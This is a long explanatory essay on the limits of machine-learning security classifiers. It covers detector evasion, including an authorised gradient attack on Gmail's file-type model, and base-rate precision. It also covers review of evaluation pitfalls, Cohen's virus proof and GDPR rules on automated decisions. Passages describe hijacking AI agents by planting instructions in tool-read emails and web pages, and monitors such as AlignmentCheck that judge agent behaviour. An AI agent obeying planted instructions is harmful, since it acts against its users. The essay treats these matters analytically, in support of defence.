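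The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a few of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that had been known for decades. They concluded that most of the detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. A phisher who redesigns a page to get past a detector also produces a page unlike the training data, so unfamiliarity doesn't show that a change was innocent. The pages studied were also only those that the detector couldn't classify with confidence, since only those were passed to experts. They would not have included any attack good enough to make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that attackers never use gradients.

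In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, since extra queries may cost less than extra time. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none included people's time.

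An attacker who finds a weakness in the model also has to get past the other defenses around it. Facebook's spam detector had four layers by then, which combined machine learning with other techniques. The first layers blocked attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Few cases reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful.

Laboratory attacks usually target a model that never changes, which is another argument for discounting them. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) retrained a detector periodically on recent data. They report that this can make gradient attacks less effective, even when the training data include no examples of such attacks. An attack prepared against an earlier version of the model may not work after retraining.

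But retraining probably helps only against attackers with an outdated copy of the model. The gradient attack on Li and colleagues' monthly updated detector still succeeded every time, because the attacker had full access to the current version. elShehaby and Matrawy can reply that outsiders don't have such access to intrusion detectors. Protection may also take little enough effort to be worth having anyway. *A No-Defense Defense* compared about 2,200 neural network configurations and found that networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to fool. One such network resisted gradient attacks better than deeper networks with adversarial training and took less time to train.

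### A test of Gmail's malware scanning

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a case in which using gradients was the easier way to attack. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind tested Gmail's attachment scanning, with the Gmail team's permission and without targeting real users. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika is one of the programs that identify file types.

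The researchers attacked Magika rather than the specialised scanners. If Magika misidentifies a document's type, the document may go to a scanner that can't recognise what is wrong with it. By changing at most 13 bytes in a file, without breaking it, they made Magika misidentify 90% of their test files, which covered seven common formats. They then sent a malicious document through Gmail to an account of their own. To do this, they also had to get round several simpler checks, in ways that might make the file harder for some recipients to open.

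Gmail used the same version of Magika that Google had published, so the researchers could calculate their changes on their own computers without sending Gmail thousands of test files. The most obvious remedy was to give Gmail a privately retrained version. Against such a version, 10-byte attacks prepared on one substitute model worked 35% of the time instead of 90%, but attacks prepared on many substitutes did much better. Adversarial training also helped against small changes, but training against 10-byte changes lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. For a service that scans billions of emails, even the smaller loss would affect many people.

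Before the model reads a file, their defence scrambles the relevant bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method. The model learns to identify files in this scrambled form. Attackers who don't know the key can't build a close copy of the model, even if they know everything else about its design. In the test, an attacker who used 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has installed it in Gmail.

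The researchers don't claim to have solved the problem. An attacker who learned the key, or who could send a very large number of test files, might still succeed. They also note that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, because malware authors can often change thousands of bytes as easily as ten. The researchers wanted to make sure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

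The test weakens the claim that gradient attacks don't matter in practice, but it doesn't show that any criminal has used one. The researchers used gradients because fooling Magika was easier than fooling the scanner behind it, which also supports the economic argument. The attack took little effort because the model was published. A company that deploys a model anyone can download should expect technically skilled attackers to study it. For a private intrusion detector, older methods remain the more likely threat.

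### What AI agents have done to attackers' costs

All these arguments depend on what attacks cost, and AI is lowering that cost. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post from November, that AI agents had attacked organisations in several sectors. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps. Martin (2026), summarising the findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software written to help organisations test their own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

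Compared with human attackers without these tools, the agents work faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures at once and cost little to run on a large scale. They can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. But the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks.

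The rise in attacks came later than the rise in capability. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that as late as 3 November, companies were fixing software flaws in record numbers, but experts had not seen a matching increase in the exploitation of them. Capability has since advanced again. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute had not planted any flaw for the models to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to install security fixes within hours.

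None of this is direct evidence that agents are evading classifiers. The NCSC found their activity "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, which suggests that attackers have mostly not needed to hide, but it warned that future tools might be stealthier. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues said that the expensive part of evading detection was the engineering work, not the mathematics, because attackers had to build a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common. AI agents are good at writing software, so this cost has probably fallen a lot. Text was already easy to vary, and code is becoming easier to vary too. Network addresses and established accounts should remain more useful as features, because attackers still have to buy or steal them.

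In the example with phases of 8, 4, 24 and 36 hours, the attack got through 17% of the time. If agents helped attackers adapt faster and cut the mutate phase from 36 hours to 4, this would rise to 30%, even though the classifier would be as accurate as before. To get back to 17%, the defender would have to detect the attack and respond within 5.6 hours instead of 12. Defenders can also use AI to work faster, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, while a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a service can do as much damage as the attack.

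## Rare attacks, unequal costs and misleading test scores

Attackers who adapt make a classifier miss more attacks. Even if none adapted, a classifier that makes very few mistakes could produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are attacks, and the classifier flags rπN of them. It also wrongly flags f(1 − π)N benign cases. Dividing the real attacks by all these alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

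precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This applies Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert.

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a classifier has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign events. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are real, so its precision is just under 1%.

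Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The fallacy is to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), his example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. Even with perfect recall, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. Lowering recall to 70% makes fairly little difference, with precision still at 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms.

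The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that an alert is real = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

In the million-event example, r/f is 99 and the odds of an attack before any alert are 1 to 9,999, so the odds after an alert are 1 to 101. A precision of 50% means even odds, which would require a false positive rate of 0.99/9,999, or about 1 in 10,000. Raising recall to 100% would add only one real alert a day. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate while recall stays at 99%.

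| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 49.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90.8% |

Judging events one at a time can make the problem look worse than it is. If an intrusion produces ten events and the classifier has a 30% chance of catching each, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one, provided its errors are independent. The defender could then use a much stricter threshold.

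Waiting for more evidence can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies based on waiting times. In the example, a second independent alarm about the same user would multiply the odds by 99 again and raise the probability of an attack from 1% to 49%. But alarms are rarely independent. An employee who sets off one alarm because of an unusual but harmless job will probably set off the next for the same reason.

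Defenders can also raise the base rate by choosing which interactions to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers 100,000 interactions, such as phone calls, of which 1% are attacks. A defence that stops 90% of the attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of the benign interactions has a precision of 47.6%. If attacks become ten times rarer, precision stays almost the same, at 47.4%, even if the false positive rate falls to 0.1%. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks are probably more common.

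### Setting the threshold by cost

Low precision matters less if false alarms are cheap and misses are expensive. Suppose a classifier's score p is the true probability that a case is an attack. A miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, both compared with making the right decision. Flagging the case then costs (1 − p)F on average, and letting it pass costs pM. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

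The spam costs below use Graham's ratio of ten to one. The other figures are made up to show how much the threshold can vary.

| Case | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| Intrusion | €100,000 | €20 of an analyst's time | 0.02% |
| Card payment of €20 | €20 | €10 | 33% |
| Card payment of €1,000 | €1,000 | €10 | 1% |
| Harmful advertisement | €1,000 | €1,000 | 50% |

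Graham's threshold of 0.9 is close to the one in the table, but he also counted words from legitimate mail twice, which made his filter even less likely to flag a real message as spam. A single threshold makes little sense for payments, because the cost of a missed fraud depends on the amount.

By this rule, even intrusion alerts with 1% precision are worth checking. An analyst needs about 102 checks to find a real attack, which cost €2,040 and may prevent a loss of €100,000. But if each check takes 15 minutes, the 10,098 daily alerts would keep about 316 people busy for an eight-hour day. The formula doesn't account for limited staff time, and it assumes that analysts examine the last alert as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. A team that can check only 100 alerts a day should rank them by expected loss and check the highest-ranked first.

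The formula also requires scores that are real probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign cases learns probabilities that assume half of all cases are attacks. Under that assumption, a score of 0.99 means the odds of an attack are 99 to 1. On the network with one attack in 10,000 events, the odds for the same score are 1 to 101. Developers can correct the classifier's odds by multiplying them by the real base-rate odds and dividing by the base-rate odds in the training data.

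The same score can also mean something different after a model is retrained. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google converts each new model's scores into probabilities, so that nobody has to readjust the thresholds by hand. The system looks for advertisements that lead to counterfeit goods, phishing sites or malware among a vast majority of honest ones.

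Sculley and colleagues say that both types of error are so costly in advertising that "we cannot trade off one against the other". This is consistent with the formula, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the best threshold is 50% whether each error costs €1 or €1 million. But even at the best single threshold, the remaining errors may cost too much. Google therefore blocks advertisements automatically only when it is highly confident, and has experts examine some of the uncertain ones.

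### Why a good ROC curve can hide poor precision

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting an ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, called the ROC-AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether attacks make up half of all cases or one in a million.

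The chart's scale is part of the problem. If the horizontal axis is 10 centimetres long, a false positive rate of 1% is one millimetre from the left edge, and a rate of 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre from it. These points are hard to tell apart by eye, yet on the network with a million daily events they correspond to precision of 1% and 50%, respectively. Nearly all of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that would be useless on that network.

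A precision–recall curve makes the false alerts visible. Arp and colleagues drew a ROC curve and a precision–recall curve for the same artificial data, which had one attack for every 100 benign examples. The ROC curve looks excellent, but at 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate there are 100 false positives for every 99 attacks detected.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the same effect in detectors for a newer kind of attack. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and other material it reads through software tools. The detectors examine a record of the agent's tool calls after each session. Abbasi and colleagues set the thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then calculated precision assuming that attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions.

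| What the detector uses | ROC-AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the variety of tools used | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| General behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| General behaviour and the order of the calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |

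In this setting, only 20 of every 1,000 sessions are attacks. The detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.879 raises about 12 false alerts for each real one.

Precision also depends on what the benign cases look like. The same detector had a precision of 11.7% when all benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were chosen to resemble attacks. A company can't predict its detector's precision from the base rate alone if its harmless traffic is more unusual than the test data.

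Rarity can change which detector is best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors for AI-generated images and found that a combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one of the single detectors. The combination ranked higher in the main test, but if 1% of images are synthetic, its precision is 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for the single detector.

Precision–recall curves can also mislead, because they depend on the share of attacks in the test data. Campos obtained a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 91.2% in his best held-out test on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, in which about 24% of flows belonged to attacks. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.3%. With one attack in 10,000 flows, the same classifier would have a precision of about 3%, even though its precision–recall curve on the original test data would have looked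 excellent.

ROC curves are still useful here because they show recall and the false positive rate, which one needs to calculate precision at another base rate. Arp and colleagues recommend looking at the curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues report both ROC and precision–recall measures, partly because other researchers have questioned the general preference for precision–recall curves when one class is rare. For a working system, the most informative results are the recall and false positive rate at the intended threshold, with precision calculated for a range of plausible base rates.

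### Ten common mistakes

The base-rate fallacy is one of ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues looked for in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. All the papers used machine learning prominently and had appeared within the previous ten years.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the cases the system will meet |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable |
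| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as later examples |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by something unrelated to the attack |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers choose settings or thresholds using the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | They don't compare the system with simpler or established methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures hide what matters in use, such as false positives |
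| Base-rate fallacy | They interpret good error rates without allowing for the rarity of attacks |
| Lab-only evaluation | They test only in a laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | They ignore attacks on the classifier itself, such as evasion and poisoning |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping, which includes failing to test in time order, affected 73%. More than half used inappropriate performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found.

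These 30 papers were not a random sample, and some of the pitfalls are hard to avoid. But the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, and many of the papers' own authors agreed with the reviewers. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and the 49 who replied reported an average of 2.77 pitfalls in their own work.

Arp and colleagues then measured how much the pitfalls can matter, using one or two published methods in each of four fields.

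Researchers often collect harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones largely from Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues did this, the Drebin classifier had 96.4% recall. When they took both kinds from Google Play, its recall fell to 84.6%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google Play had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

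**Finding flaws in source code.** VulDeePecker, a neural network, reads short pieces of code and predicts whether they contain a security flaw. In its dataset, some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe code, so a model can use buffer size as a shortcut. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, a simple linear classifier using sequences of up to three code fragments caught 96.3% of the flaws, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. VulDeePecker therefore missed about five times as many flaws, but the ROC-AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.986 for the linear classifier and 0.984 for VulDeePecker.

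Two leading methods learned to identify which of 204 programmers had written a program, using entries from a coding competition. Many entrants had pasted the same personal template into every entry, including code they never used. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the methods could learn real differences in style without the unused code.

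Kitsune, a network intrusion detector, combines several neural networks and computes 115 features for each packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and flags unusual totals, using a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack unrealistically easy to spot. The result is little evidence of how well packet counting would work elsewhere, but it shows that this recording could not justify a complicated detector.

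### Has practice improved?

Later reviews have found similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues, including Arp, examined 72 papers on large language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, most of them new or more serious with such models, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. In one experiment, leaking 20% of the test data into training raised the F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. Outsiders often cannot rule out such leaks, because many developers no longer disclose what they trained their models on.

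*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to security. In this method, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Every paper had at least two of eleven pitfalls, and the average was 5.8 per paper.

These counts show that the problems persisted in new fields after Arp and colleagues published their warning. They can't establish a trend, because each review used a different list and covered a different type of research.

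Base rates still get little attention. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents. In test sets with both normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven evaluations reported no test on data from a second source.

Their own experiments show why a second source of test data matters. One detector, which read the full text of each session, had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the benchmark that supplied its training data and 0.520 on another. In the first benchmark, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. The program that generated the data had produced many such clues.

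Poor tests also make it hard to learn which methods work. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) describes three comparisons of intrusion detection algorithms, each of which ranks a different type first. One reports 99.9% accuracy for random forests and 98% for two types of neural network. Le attributes the disagreement to differences in how the studies tested the algorithms, which can change a score by more than the gaps between algorithms.

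### Will better models solve the problem?

Better models and more careful tests could remove these problems. Bayes' rule only determines how low the error rate must be, and some systems may reach that rate. When Axelsson compared detectors from the 1990s with his requirement, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, but the best signature-based system came close.

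An error rate that is acceptable in one setting may be too high in another where malicious files are rarer. The Windows malware detector tested on BODMAS had a false positive rate of around 0.1% with monthly retraining. If it also caught nearly all malware, about 91% of its alerts would be correct where one file in 100 was malicious, but only about 9% where one in 10,000 was.

When a network carries a lot of traffic, even a small false positive rate produces many false alerts. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests detectors for attacks that flood an industrial network with traffic. Their false positive rates range from 0.56% to 1.19%, and the test network carried 340 flows a second, or about 29 million a day. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, the detectors would produce roughly 165,000 to 350,000 false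 alerts a day. A flood consists of many flows, so the system could wait for a burst of alerts before it acts, but that would not help against an intruder who makes only a few connections.

Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The recent increase in AI-assisted attacks eases the problem only slightly. If attacks on the network with a million daily events doubled to 200, precision would rise from 1% to 1.9%.

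A more capable model doesn't always lower the error rate either. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. On one benchmark, replacing Llama 3.3, an older open model, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut the false positive rate from 17.3% to 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, that raises precision from 9.6% to 32%. On the other benchmark, the same replacement lowered precision from 7.3% to 5.4%.

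Proving that a model is good enough is also hard. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n independent benign cases, one can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. The text-reading detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions in its test, so its false positive rate could still be nearly 0.4%. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, its precision could be as low as 2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 benign cases without a false alarm, and that result may no longer hold once the data drift.

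*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month trial of a better model on live data. Investigators reviewed 173 of its alerts and 1,925 from the existing rules. The model's precision was 13.3%, compared with 3.7% for the rules, and it raised 57.6% fewer alerts. Most of its alerts were still false, but investigators checked between six and seven false alerts for each real one instead of 26. The trial measured only precision and the number of alerts, so the model may have missed abuse that the rules caught.

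## What a classifier cannot decide alone

Lower error rates would reduce false alerts, but three limits would remain. A short proof from the 1980s shows that no program can identify every computer virus without error. No classifier can tell from network traffic alone whether the network's owner permits that traffic. European law reserves some decisions about people for humans, however accurate the software is. These limits are easy to confuse because each can be described as something a machine cannot decide, but a remedy for one does little about the others.

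### A program that does the opposite

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a detector could examine any program and determine whether it was a virus. Suppose that such a detector, D, exists, and that it always finishes and is always right. Cohen then describes a program called "contradictory-virus", which works as follows:

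1. It runs D on its own code. This is possible because a program can contain a copy of D and can read its own text.
2. If D returns "virus", it infects nothing.
3. If D returns "not a virus", it infects another program.

If D returns "virus", the program never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects another one, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. Since both answers are wrong, no such detector can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure always finishes with the right answer.

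D's developers could add an exception for this one program, but somebody could then write another program that runs the updated detector and does the opposite of what it predicts. Every detector therefore misclassifies some program, although any given program can be classified correctly by some detector. Cohen illustrated this with a simple virus that writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects, so that it can recognise those files later. A check for that line reliably detects this virus but misses a version that writes 123456 instead.

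Cohen extended the argument to viruses that rewrite themselves, such as one that inserts random, harmless statements into each new copy. He showed that whether two programs do the same thing is also undecidable, so a defender cannot rely on proving that the copies are equivalent to recognise them all. Two programs can run the detector on themselves, then print different numbers if it returns "yes" and behave identically if it returns "no", which makes either answer wrong.

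Running a program and watching it doesn't avoid the problem, because a virus can stay inactive until a certain date or input.

### Useful detectors that sometimes err

The proof rules out only a detector that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. A detector that blocks every program outside a short list of trusted ones can catch all viruses, but it also blocks a lot of harmless software. A detector that can return "don't know" can be right every time it gives a verdict. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and misses to catch a large number of viruses. He proposed reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, and warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

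The proof also doesn't show how often a detector will fail. The Windows detector tested on BODMAS caught nearly all malware from familiar families, while the Android detector tested on LAMDA eventually missed most malware. Undecidability applies equally to both, so it can't explain the difference. Drift and the choice of training data are much better explanations.

Real computers have finite memory, so a detector could in principle follow a program through every state the machine can reach. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

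Cohen's proof also doesn't apply to everything that security classifiers examine. A card payment, for example, can't run the bank's fraud detector and change itself in response. If the bank can't tell a thief's payment from the cardholder's, it can settle the question by calling the cardholder.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some language models cannot be reliably protected by a filter that runs much faster than the model, because no such filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, so the result rules out a fast filter guaranteed to work for every model but doesn't show that existing filters are useless.

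Since perfect detection is impossible, defenders need to limit the damage from mistakes. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) analysed how far a virus can spread under different restrictions on sharing. If users are divided into groups that can't exchange programs, an infection stays within one group. A system that can only display files can't be infected. He concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Defenders therefore have to choose how much sharing to give up, and a better classifier can let them give up less.

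### The same traffic, allowed and banned

Cohen's definition of a virus doesn't mention harm. One of his examples asks the user's permission, then compresses programs and adds a copy of itself to each. He estimated that it could save more than half of the disk space that programs take up. A perfect virus detector would flag it because it meets his definition, and somebody would still have to decide whether it was welcome.

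A semantic gap separates an unusual event from an attack that matters. Sommer and Paxson's example is peer-to-peer file sharing, in which computers send pieces of files directly to each other. A university may tolerate it while a company bans it, although the traffic looks the same on both networks.

Suppose a vendor sells one detector to 100 organisations, of which 60 ban file sharing and 40 allow it. If the detector uses only the traffic, it must give the same verdict on file sharing everywhere, so it will be wrong at at least 40 sites. Collecting more traffic won't help, because the missing information is each site's policy. A single setting that each organisation can switch on or off would correct these errors.

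That solution works only when the policy is clear. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that many policies are vague. A site might tolerate file sharing as long as nobody distributes inappropriate material or uses too much of the network's capacity. A detector would then have to apply that site's definitions of "inappropriate" and "too much", which Sommer and Paxson considered beyond any system available in 2010.

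### Can language models close the gap?

Language models can now use much of this information, so vague wording in a policy no longer prevents software from making a decision. Suppose a laboratory computer uploads 40 gigabytes overnight through a file-sharing program. The university's policy permits such programs for research data, and according to a request from the previous week, the laboratory is about to publish a large dataset. An anomaly detector could report only the unusual volume. A language model with access to the policy and the request could connect them with the upload and allow it, but flag the same upload if it came from the payroll office.

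It is less clear how reliably models do this. Abbasi and colleagues used a prompt called AlignmentCheck to have models judge an AI agent's purpose, and the results were mixed even with a newer model. Thurner and colleagues found scepticism among practitioners, but this is weak evidence because interviews record opinions, not error rates. A more direct test would give a model the same traffic under two policies, one that permits it and one that bans it, and count how often the verdict changes to match the policy.

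Even a model that passed this test would be limited to the information it could read. If a manager approved the upload in a conversation, there is no record of the approval. Encryption may hide whether the files are research data or stolen exam papers. An intruder using a researcher's account can also file a false request or name the stolen files after a research project. Reading more context helps the defender, but it also gives the attacker more places to plant misleading information.

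Sometimes the organisation hasn't decided what its policy means. If the rules permit "reasonable" use and nobody has settled whether 40 gigabytes is reasonable, a language model can offer a sensible interpretation. But if the detector acts on it, the model's interpretation becomes policy. The organisation may accept that for file sharing but not for anything that could get an employee dismissed.

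The remedy for the semantic gap is therefore information about the site: written policies, records that the detector can check, and a person with enough local knowledge to answer questions the records don't cover. An analyst at an outside security company who sees only the alert and the traffic lacks the same information as the classifier.

### Decisions that need an accountable person

Even with a clear policy and a very accurate classifier, a company may not be allowed to act on the score alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts certain automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply: there is a decision about a person, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract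 is a legal effect. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

Most of a spam filter's decisions probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because moving one message to the junk folder rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Blocking a suspicious network connection usually isn't a decision about a person. Closing a bank account or suspending someone's means of earning a living is much more likely to be covered.

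The article allows a company to fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. According to the regulation's preamble, such a law may authorise fraud and tax-evasion monitoring. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

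A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, just by having an employee approve every score. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the employee's involvement to be meaningful, not token. It is hard to tell from results alone whether a review meets that standard. A reviewer who agrees with the classifier in 99% of cases may be approving almost everything without looking, or the classifier may be right 99% of the time.

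In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 over practices from 2018 to 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that low ratings had led to automatic permanent deactivation, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Because the fine covered all of these practices, it doesn't show how much Uber would have been fined for the fraud suspensions alone.

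Euronext reports that Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare. Uber replied that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated drivers for suspected fraud without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed the fine, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has yet made a final ruling.

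The case conflicts with the argument for speed that Facebook's engineers made. A fast, imprecise response may limit an attack, but a suspended driver loses income from the first hour. The authority's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), said: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." If a human must review a suspension first, a platform that wants to respond at once would need a milder measure, such as holding back the disputed fare until someone has looked at the trip.

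### When a score is already a decision

Security companies often sell scores and leave the decision to their customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. If only the refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply at most to the lender, and not to the agency that produced the decisive score.

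The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges saw a risk that companies could otherwise get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If the banks close nearly every account that scores above 0.9, the seller may legally be making the decisions, even though it never closes an account. The score is closer to advice if bank staff gather other evidence and often reach a different conclusion. The court didn't specify what percentage of scores the banks would have to follow for the seller to count as the decision-maker.

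People also have a right to an explanation, which conflicts with Bursztein's advice to reveal as little as possible about each decision. As Rijo describes, the court ruled in February 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company can't refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret, but must submit that claim to the competent authority or a court. How much a company can keep secret about its fraud detector will therefore depend on how authorities and courts judge such claims.

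### Complaints, and the law in late 2026

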